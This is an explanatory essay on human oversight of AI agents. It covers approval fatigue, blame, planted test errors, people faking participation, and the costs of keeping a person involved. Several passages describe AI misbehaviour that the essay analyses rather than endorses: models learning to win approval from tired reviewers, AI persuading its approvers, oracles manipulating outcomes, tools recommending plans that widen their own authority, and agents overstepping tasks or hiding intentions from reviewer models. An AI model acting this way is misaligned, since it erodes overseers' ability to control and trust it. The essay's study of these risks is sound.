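The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it then did, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Trusting the plan is risky because, like the identical logs in Li and colleagues' example, it looks the same whether or not the agent followed it. There were exceptions, such as one developer who read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would make decisions that relied on somebody knowing exactly how the code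 worked.

Schulman proposes testing people's understanding before they approve an action. This might catch someone who had lost track, but it would do less to stop skills fading over months. To maintain those skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which also ensures that the organisation still has someone who understands it.

The evidence that overseers of AI agents lose skill is weak. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of a possible loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. That study was observational, so other changes in the clinics may explain the result. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI's help, but writing an essay is a very different task from supervising an agent. The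 case for practising without AI rests mostly on the inference that if disuse causes the loss, regular use of the skill should prevent it. Such practice also slows work, because people return to their old speed while they do it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Search engines give people results to evaluate, they write, whereas agents require people to authorise actions, often as part of a long plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Adaptation may also be a problem in itself, since data on coding agents show that many developers have already adapted by turning off the approval prompts.

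### When attention isn't enough

Even a fresh, skilled and sceptical reviewer can fail if the system around them is bad. Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways in which human involvement fails into five categories:

| Where the failure lies | Examples |
|---|---|
| The AI | Unexpected inputs, or behaviour nobody anticipated |
| The process | Too little time or power to act, late warnings, unrealistic expectations |
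| The interface | Incomplete or incomprehensible information, poor training |
| The person | Automation bias, fatigue, stress, lack of courage |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or social expectations |

Only the fourth of the table's five rows concerns the person's attention and character. The person usually has no say over the other four, and designers also contribute to much of the fourth, for example by sending too many prompts.

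One of their examples involves no AI. When Notre-Dame caught fire in April 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office a "fire" message without the exact location. The employee on duty was unsupervised and on his third day. He phoned a guard to check the attic, a climb of about six minutes, but the guard went up the wrong stairs into the neighbouring building. The employee then tried to reach his manager, who didn't answer. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. More vigilance from the employee would have changed little, because he knew about the fire from the start.

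In April 2025, two men allegedly got firearms past an AI security scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. Staff searched the people it flagged, and early reports suggested human error in those searches. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the scanner may have produced many false alarms. Staff who search hundreds of innocent people in a rush before a match get tired and learn that most flags are false alarms.

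Permission prompts can fail in the same way as the message at Notre-Dame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports in which the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which the user can't learn by rereading the request. The designer has to address this and can show the action's effects, though even Hossain and colleagues' best screen let many harmful requests through.

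Chiodo and colleagues also cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. Training can help with understanding and perhaps with self-control, but only the organisation can give someone the power to intervene.

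### Who gets the blame

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for an automated system that they had little ability to control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person's presence protects the system and its makers.

In Chiodo and colleagues' account of the 2018 Uber crash, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. For the next 4.1 seconds the software misclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, because its developers hadn't programmed it to recognise people crossing outside a crosswalk. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but didn't warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before, roughly how long a person takes to react. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds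 before the car hit.

The operator was partly to blame. They had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and might have braked in time if they had been watching the road. But the car had given them nothing to do, and its warning came too late for anyone to react. The operator, not Uber, bore both the criminal and civil liability.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". An approval gate can easily do this, because it records who approved each action. If an agent sends a $40,000 payment to a fraudster, the log shows which manager approved it, but may not show that the screen left out the bank details or that the manager had 300 other requests to answer that day.

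It is reasonable to blame an approver who had good information, enough time and the power to refuse. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a better standard than whether somebody signed off. Mitchell and colleagues suggest removing targets that reward fast approval and not choosing approvers who benefit from saying yes.

### A thousand targets in a day

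These questions matter most when the action is an attack. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

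Press reports citing US officials have attributed that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

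A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and may have started days earlier. The public also doesn't know whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike could see, or whether they could have delayed it.

The reported causes would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, even a careful person might have approved the strike, because they lacked the information they needed. If somebody ignored warnings, the right information existed but the process allowed the strike to go ahead without it. If people relied too much on the AI, they may have had both the information and the authority to stop the strike but not used them. A human made the final decision in all three versions, so knowing this doesn't show which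 one is correct.

### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are exercising judgement by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airport security does this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures screeners see. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted errors canaries, and suggest giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

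A few planted errors, or canaries, can show how well a reviewer is checking. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, while one who catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's study, would miss all three about 64% of the time. Planted errors also make bad requests more common, which may give people more reason to look. The organisation has to make sure that approving one isn't dangerous.

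Mitchell and colleagues also suggest signals that are easier to collect, such as whether people take less time over each decision or stop asking for more information, but these are easy to misread. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical time between code being submitted and reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the number of comments fell. The code was probably waiting in a queue for most of that time, so the longer delay isn't evidence of closer reading. This monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and people who know that a manager is timing them can wait before clicking without giving the decision more thought.

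Poor review could also affect the AI. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and a tired reviewer may approve a summary because it is fluent and confident. If developers count that approval as a success, the model can learn to write summaries that tired people approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but don't show that it has happened. It could happen without the AI deliberately trying to persuade people.

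Planted errors would help here too, because they measure the reviewer separately from the action under review. If a reviewer misses most of them, that reviewer's approval is very little evidence of whether an action was good, and developers could leave it out of the training data. If even rested, well-trained reviewers keep missing the planted errors, the organisation would know that the problem is either the information reviewers see at the gate or the task they are given there.

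## Can the requirement be met without a real human contribution?

Careless reviewers are at least the people the designer had in mind. A system can also satisfy a participation requirement when no person has judged or written anything, or when a person gives a judgement that the AI put in their head. There are five main ways for the requirement to fail like this:

- A model stands in for the person.
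- A person passes on an AI's words as their own.
- The AI shapes the judgement that it then receives.
- Somebody arranges the work so that the requirement never applies.
- The AI recommends that people give it more authority, and they agree.

Stand-ins and borrowed words are forms of substitution, which means meeting the requirement with something other than the person's own judgement or authorship. In the other three cases nobody has to fake anything. (Christiano's design, which openly replaces most human answers with predictions, is a different matter because everyone involved knows about it.)

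### A model in the person's place

In *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, Zagarella (2026) writes that records of what an agent did usually trace its authority back to a key, an account or a running program. No standard part of such a record establishes that an identified person was live and present. If a manager's account approves a $40,000 invoice, the log may look the same whether the manager or a program gave the approval. Zagarella's paper is one person's draft proposal, not an agreed standard.

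The manager has an obvious reason to let a program review the requests, since reading them takes time and the pay is the same either way. The program may also be a poor judge. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites studies in which AI reviewers of scientific papers gave inflated scores and failed to tell strong papers from weak ones. A better model might fix that, but it could still make many of the same mistakes as the model whose work it was approving.

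The natural response is to require proof that a person is there. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as reading distorted letters, but AI systems can now solve them and can also fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence. *Personhood credentials* (2024) therefore proposes a digital credential that an issuer gives only to a real person who hasn't already received one from that issuer. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are. Credentials would expire or need regular re-authentication, to limit theft and transfer.

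The limit of one per person is the most useful part, because it makes it much harder for one operator to pose as a thousand voters or survey respondents. It helps less with an approval gate, where the intended approver is already known and the doubt is whether she was present when the approval was given.

Even a perfect credential doesn't show whether the person it identifies did the thinking behind an answer. The identity company World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, verifies people by scanning their irises. Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that in March 2026 World launched a toolkit that lets a verified person register one or many AI agents under their own identity. Each agent can then prove to a website that a real, unique person is behind it. This discloses the delegation and lets the website see when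 a thousand agents belong to one person. But if the website took the proof as evidence of human judgement, it could accept a thousand answers that the person had never considered.

Some AI systems that stand in for human participants admit that they are AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested browser agents, which are AI systems that operate a web browser, on an online survey. The agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer questions that weren't meant for them. It is therefore worth asking participants whether they are AI, but this works only while developers train their models to answer honestly and users don't choose models that lie.

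### Borrowed words

A credential doesn't help if the right person hands in an AI's answer as their own. Researchers noticed this early among crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and on summaries from ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new ones. Between 33% and 46% seemed to involve a language model, depending on the classifier's confidence threshold. The sample was very small and the task was unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, but the task was originally designed to study how people summarise.

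Later evidence suggests that the problem depends heavily on who is answering. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone whose copying and pasting looked suspicious or who said they had used AI, which was 8% of the people recruited through Prolific and 83.7% of those recruited through Mechanical Turk. Many of the flagged people probably weren't reading much either, since only 67.4% of them got a simple comprehension question right, compared with 90.9% of the others.

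Simple countermeasures had mixed results. When the researchers asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone did, but they had flagged only four people in the original group. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste removed much of the AI text but didn't produce much human thought in its place. At least 27.5% of people may still have used AI, and 29.4% of the responses were of very low quality, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about handling data.

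Crowd workers have little stake in their answers, but scientists reviewing each other's papers have also broken rules against using language models. In 2026, some reviewers for ICML, a large machine learning conference, agreed to use no language models at all. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that a model would follow but a human reader wouldn't see, then looked for the results in the reviews. They caught 795 reviews by 506 people, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). They rejected 497 papers as a penalty, while admitting that the check might catch only the most careless cases.

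It probably did. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed the conference's reviewers anonymously, and 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model. Other reviewers worked under a looser rule, which allowed help with understanding papers and polishing text but not with judging the paper. Of these, 36.5% admitted a use that the rule prohibited. A commercial classifier labelled only about half of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, whereas the hidden instructions had flagged about 1.5% of all of them. (The classifier makes mistakes, and the survey left out the people who had already been caught, so none of these figures is exact.)

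Reviewers gave workload as one of their reasons. Of the 506 people caught, 398 were authors whom the conference required to review in return for submitting a paper. Busy people who are required to take part when they would rather be doing something else have a reason to fake their participation.

Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some willing reviewers to the ban or the looser rule. The two groups' scores for the same papers differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale. Human authorship may still have affected the scores. The ban raised the share of human-written reviews only from 35.4% to 48.2%, so the difference between the groups would reflect only about an eighth of any effect of AI text. The scores also don't measure whether the conference accepted the right papers.

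Software that inspects a finished text can't determine who did the thinking. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often labelled a review as AI-written when a person had written it and a model had only polished it. A polished review may still contain only human judgement, and a person can type out a review by hand without contributing any judgement of their own.

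Records of the writing process are better evidence. People composing a text tend to slow down where the content is harder, while people copying one type more evenly. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) measures this as the correlation between the complexity of a passage and the gaps between keystrokes, which is between 0.35 and 0.55 for composition and below 0.15 for copying. The method needs only keystroke timing, so it is less intrusive than recording the screen.

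Such a record of keystrokes could show that a reviewer composed the wording, but the reviewer might still have taken the opinion from a chatbot and reworded it. An honest contributor such as janus could also fail this check, because the saved branches in Loom show janus's work and the keystrokes don't.

ICLR, another machine learning conference, instead requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for whatever it writes. This is easier for reviewers to accept than a ban and gives them a reason to check the text. But a reviewer who submits an AI's opinion without checking it can make the same disclosure as one who spent a day on the review.

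### When the AI persuades its judge

A person can pay full attention, write every word of a judgement, and still have taken the judgement itself from the AI. Training a model on people's approvals can teach it to please tired reviewers and to persuade alert ones to approve things they shouldn't.

AI is already very good at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chat by text with a persuader, and rate it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The four experiments collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

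| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance, and competed for a £1,000 prize. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. In another experiment, people could donate to charity from a £1 bonus. The AI raised about 21 pence more than the control conversation did, and professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more than the control.

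The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It averaged 294 words per message and replied within a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

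Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinions, but less so about approving a payment, because the money is sent the same day.

Hidden persuasion was much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

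The eight weeks changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the single conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader scale, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the eight weeks and 0.36 for the single conversation.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the hidden group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even among people who did get the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is a weak argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

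Neither experiment tested expert approvers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the experts were the persuaders, and their audience was online participants giving opinions on public policy. An engineer deciding whether a wing is strong enough has training and test results to draw on, and a professional reputation to protect. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0), but these participants were well-informed members of the public, not specialists.

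Still, the main obstacle to hidden persuasion wouldn't protect an approver. The chatbot had to wait for someone to mention the economy, whereas every approval request brings up the action the agent needs approved. In that respect a request is more like the open conversation, though usually much shorter. The trial by Chanda and colleagues is closer to the approver's situation. In that trial, physicians often gave up correct answers when the AI's sources seemed to support a wrong one.

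### Narrower questions and other advisers

A designer could limit how much an agent writes when it asks for approval. The result with the slowed-down AI suggests this would help, though the AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. A limit could also cut facts that the approver needs.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) went further and assumed an AI (the "oracle" here is the machine, not the person) clever enough to write a message that would persuade people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth" design lets the AI choose only from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. For example, an approver might ask which of five suppliers is most likely to deliver on time and get back only a name, with no argument.

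This prevents the AI from giving a persuasive speech, but even a single name can change what happens. If the AI names a company whose shares will rise, people may buy the shares and make the prediction come true. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists this among the basic problems with asking an AI for predictions. Answers that are safe individually can also be dangerous together if an AI plans across several questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke would reward it for each answer separately.

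Their other design, the "counterfactual" oracle, deals with self-fulfilling answers by scoring only the ones that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *o* is the answer and *F* is the true value. *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. *S* is a scoring rule such as −(*F* − *o*)², which gives the best average score to an honest estimate. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when there are readers.

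In their test, a company's profit depended partly on what the oracle predicted. Suppose the company would make 6 if nobody saw a prediction, and that publishing a prediction *o* changes the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o*. An oracle rewarded for being right in public would do best by saying 10.5, because

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5

The prediction would be perfectly accurate only because the oracle had made it. A counterfactual oracle predicts 6, which is what the company would have made without the prediction, but the company then makes 7.8. For some questions, people want this kind of answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks, where a good warning should lead people to prevent the predicted harm.

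This design works only for questions whose answers a machine can check later. A machine can check whether a delivery arrived, but it may not be able to check whether the company should have ordered it, and approvers often have to decide whether to order something. The design can therefore improve the advice an approver gets without replacing the approver's judgement.

Approvers could also consult an independent adviser, human or AI, that gains nothing from approval. But an adviser that sees only the agent's account of the action cannot see what the agent overlooked, and another AI may make the same mistakes as the agent. A human colleague who checks the original records would be better, but this takes another person's time.

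Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders audit chatbots by giving them the same prompts over time and looking for changes in the answers. Hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes, so a consistent slant should be detectable. This audit wouldn't reveal whether one manager was misled about one invoice.

### Keeping work out of the rule's reach

An organisation can comply fully with its participation requirement while very little of its work falls under it. Often the organisation itself decides which actions are consequential, what the spending limit is, and which category each job belongs to, and its own work is delayed when a person has to be involved.

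In Tan's engineering framework, some units of a job need a named person's recorded judgement and others can pass on an automatic check alone. The firm that sorts the units also employs the engineers who would have to sign. If a unit could plausibly go either way and the deadline is close, the firm will probably choose the automatic check. Over a few hundred units, these choices could remove most of the human judgement from the job without anyone lying.

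The wording of a rule can also leave unclear what is allowed. ICML's looser policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper but not to find its strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer who asks a model what is new in a paper could be doing either. Respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues said that being unsure where to draw the line was a reason for breaking the rules.

The best remedy is to have someone who isn't hurt by the delay decide which work needs a person, and to treat any unsorted work as needing one, much as Liu's "Default-Block" does. An outside inspector could also check a random sample of the work that went through without anyone's approval. If a tenth of that work should have gone to a person, a sample of 50 would include none of it only about 0.5% of the time.

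But a sample like that would almost certainly miss one disastrous action among 100,000 harmless ones. The inspector also applies the rule as written, so a rule that is too narrow will pass every inspection. Customers can't easily tell a firm with real review from one with good paperwork, and if they choose by price, the paperwork may win. (Lo and Zhao's model has a similar result, in which helpful systems die out if people can't tell which ones helped.)

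### Advice to give the AI more power

Karnofsky's tool AI was supposed to keep people in charge because it only recommends plans. Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that the plans themselves could undo this. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People ask a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they control.
2. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is clever and unusually effective.
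3. A plan that makes full use of it will usually beat a plan that doesn't.
4. So for almost any goal, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal".

This plan looks better as the tool gets smarter. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. Suppose a company asks for the cheapest way to settle 10,000 invoices a month. Having clerks check each payment costs money, while letting the tool pay the invoices directly costs almost nothing. A tool that only ranks plans by cost will put direct payment first.

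The plan could change who decides without saying so. Armstrong points out that the tool might become an agent as a side effect of something complicated, or that the plan might lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. In the second case, a person would still approve everything, but the approvals would mean very little.

One commenter replied that a tool does nothing by default, and that if people tell it to do a limited task and stop, it won't create an agent, because an agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop as instructed, and the plan can still turn it into an agent if people follow it.

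The commenter had a better point about Google Maps, which doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. A route planner compares only routes, so it can't recommend that the driver give up control of the car. Designers could restrict other tools in the same way by excluding every plan that changes the tool's own permissions. Armstrong agreed that the main question was how far his simple case applied to real systems.

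A restriction like that deals with the direct version of the plan. It is less effective against side effects, because somebody has to recognise that a plan to speed up payments would also reduce the number of approvals. It also suits narrow tasks better than open-ended ones, where people use the tool to get plans they wouldn't have thought of.

Another commenter worried that people would hand over control gradually, since "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Each step might well be a good idea. The tool may be better than the clerks at paying invoices, and a manager who has followed its last 300 recommendations without trouble has decent evidence for following the next one.

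Whenever a plan would widen an AI's authority, an organisation could require people to decide on that change separately, without the AI's advice. They could compare the AI's current authority with what it had a year earlier, which would reveal any gradual expansion that individual approvals didn't show. They would still have to judge whether the AI had earned the extra authority, and much of the evidence might come from the AI's own records.

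## What does required participation cost, and will it be kept?

Even genuine human participation takes time, and whoever pays for that time can stop paying. The essayist Gwern expected that they usually would.

### Why agents beat tools

Karnofsky hoped that an AI that only gives advice could supply most of the benefit of an agent with much less danger. Gwern questioned this on economic grounds, because a tool leaves the last step to a person, who costs money and takes time. People who look up directions want to be at their destination without driving there, and a trading firm would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds.

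Gwern also claimed that agents learn better because they can choose what to find out. If a machine part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, a system that receives test results at random temperatures needs roughly 1,000 of them to find the limit to within a degree. A system that picks its own tests can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish in ten tests, because each one halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For toy problems like this one, choosing the examples cuts the number needed from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the error allowed.

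Gwern's bigger example is the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Experts also avoid the stupidest mistakes, so a system that learns only from their games never sees what happens after one. An agent can always act as a tool by only talking, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

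The argument about learning is a weaker objection to participation requirements than the economic one. Much of what Gwern counts as action happens inside the computer, such as choosing which examples to train on or how long to think. AlphaGo's practice games, for example, affected nobody. A system could learn in all these ways and still wait for a person's approval before any of its decisions took effect. The argument is stronger when a system can learn something only by acting in the outside world, such as how customers respond to a new price. Requiring approval then slows the learning as well as the work.

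In 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, forum users discussed the question *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing chatbots, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because developers were turning them into agents as fast as they could. Another thought some older fears about agents now looked mistaken, and contrasted a 2017 story, in which it was very hard to get a machine to fill a cauldron without disaster, with ChatGPT, which mostly showed common sense about what people meant.

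Agents are now ordinary products, so Gwern's economic forecast has held up well. The claim about learning looks more mixed, because the agents' underlying models learned a great deal by passively predicting text before developers trained them to act. The agents' common sense also makes it harder to justify requiring a person at every step, because customers mostly see the agents getting things right.

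### Twenty times faster at most

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. Let *h* be the share of the original work that people must still do at their old speed, and let *s* be how many times faster AI does the rest. The whole job then runs

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast as before. However large *s* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/*h*. If people must do 5% of the original work, the limit is 1/0.05, or 20.

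| AI's speed on the other 95% | Speed of the whole job | Share of the time that people take | Further speed-up from replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 34% | 1.45 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 84% | 5.95 times |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 98% | 51 times |

The last column assumes that AI would do the people's part as fast as it does everything else. People work at the same speed in every row, but the gain in speed from replacing them grows from 45% to fiftyfold. Christiano thought people could probably tolerate an overhead below 1%. But if people's work took 1% of the original time and everything else became 1,000 times faster, that work would take up 91% of the new total time.

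In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person causes half the delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed. Gwern therefore wasn't surprised by the collapse of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. No firm of that kind could stay profitable with many people in the process, so nobody was in a good position to stop the losses.

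Amdahl's law describes a single job whose steps have to wait for each other. An agent waiting for a manager to read one invoice can start on the next, so for many kinds of work the requirement adds to wages more than it slows the work. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each request can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, so 1,000 requests a day would take 11 reviewers. A company can also lower *h* by having people approve larger pieces of work, but each approval then covers more work that nobody has examined.

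AI companies have run into this limit themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June 2026 the company was citing Amdahl's law, with human review of code as its bottleneck. In the second quarter of that year, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa's models all put the gain in a researcher's output at more than double. In the simplest version of Amdahl's law, an exact doubling would mean that about 43% of the original work still ran at its old speed. (Kwa presents the estimate as a personal opinion, and some colleagues disagree.)

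### Does a person improve the result?

The delay might be worth it if the work came out better. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

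When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to outperform either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. Combining them worked better for creating something than for making decisions, although only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation and the average gain there could have been due to chance. The experiments used systems that are now very old, so the sizes of the effects mean little today. If the pattern still holds, though, adding a person becomes more likely to make the result worse on every task where AI overtakes people.

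Research from 2025 and 2026 hasn't found large gains from adding people either. In the broad tests by Xu, Shi and their colleagues, combining people's answers with an AI's barely changed accuracy, and a person's approval would have added very little to Anthropic's classifier.

Jain and colleagues had more success by giving people only the sentences the AI was least confident about. Even so, people had to judge 280 sentences to get about 30 more right than the AI would have, or about nine judgements for each extra correct answer. That is little work to prevent a mistake that could ground an aircraft, but a lot to prevent a wrong date in a chatbot's answer.

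People also contribute when they know something the AI can't see, and when they are still working out their goal, as the librarian was with her poster. This advantage may shrink in some kinds of work. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

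In advanced chess, a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were winning by leaving most of the play to programs and choosing well among their suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The human partner now mostly prepares openings before the game.

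Chess has a fixed goal and an undisputed winner, so it is about the worst case for human participation. Gwern's other example, that human error causes most airline accidents, is weaker evidence. Accident counts leave out the accidents that pilots prevented, so they don't measure how often an aircraft without a pilot would have crashed.

### A few approvals fewer

Before April 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could either approve each action that went beyond a restricted part of the computer or give the agent full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI added a mode in which another model gives most of the approvals.

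They argue that frequent prompts made Codex less safe. Some users got so frustrated that they gave Codex full access. Others wrote rules that let too much through, and a sizeable minority inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Users also approved commands they didn't understand, out of fatigue or inexperience. An agent also can't work through a long job in the background if it stops every few minutes to ask about a harmless web page.

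In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted someone under the old arrangement, compared with three with the reviewing model. The model caught 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

Having a model review actions could be an improvement even if an attentive person would catch more. If the 62% of Anthropic's users who had skipped permission prompts in some way had switched off every prompt, a perfect human reviewer would protect only the other 38%, whereas a model that catches 90% of harmful actions and that nobody switches off would prevent 90% of them. The real difference is probably smaller, since many of those users skipped prompts only some of the time. OpenAI could also have tried fewer or clearer prompts before handing the job to a model.

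Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled the reviewer, and that the reviewer isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. They still hope people will eventually be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees. They add in a footnote that this "far future" might come as soon as late 2026.

### Who leads the research?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise. This is the level just below full autonomy on a scale from Epoch AI, a research non-profit, that starts at no AI involvement. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

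The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude was therefore rating its own importance, and the ratings could easily have been too high or too low.

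Outsiders can't check much of this yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

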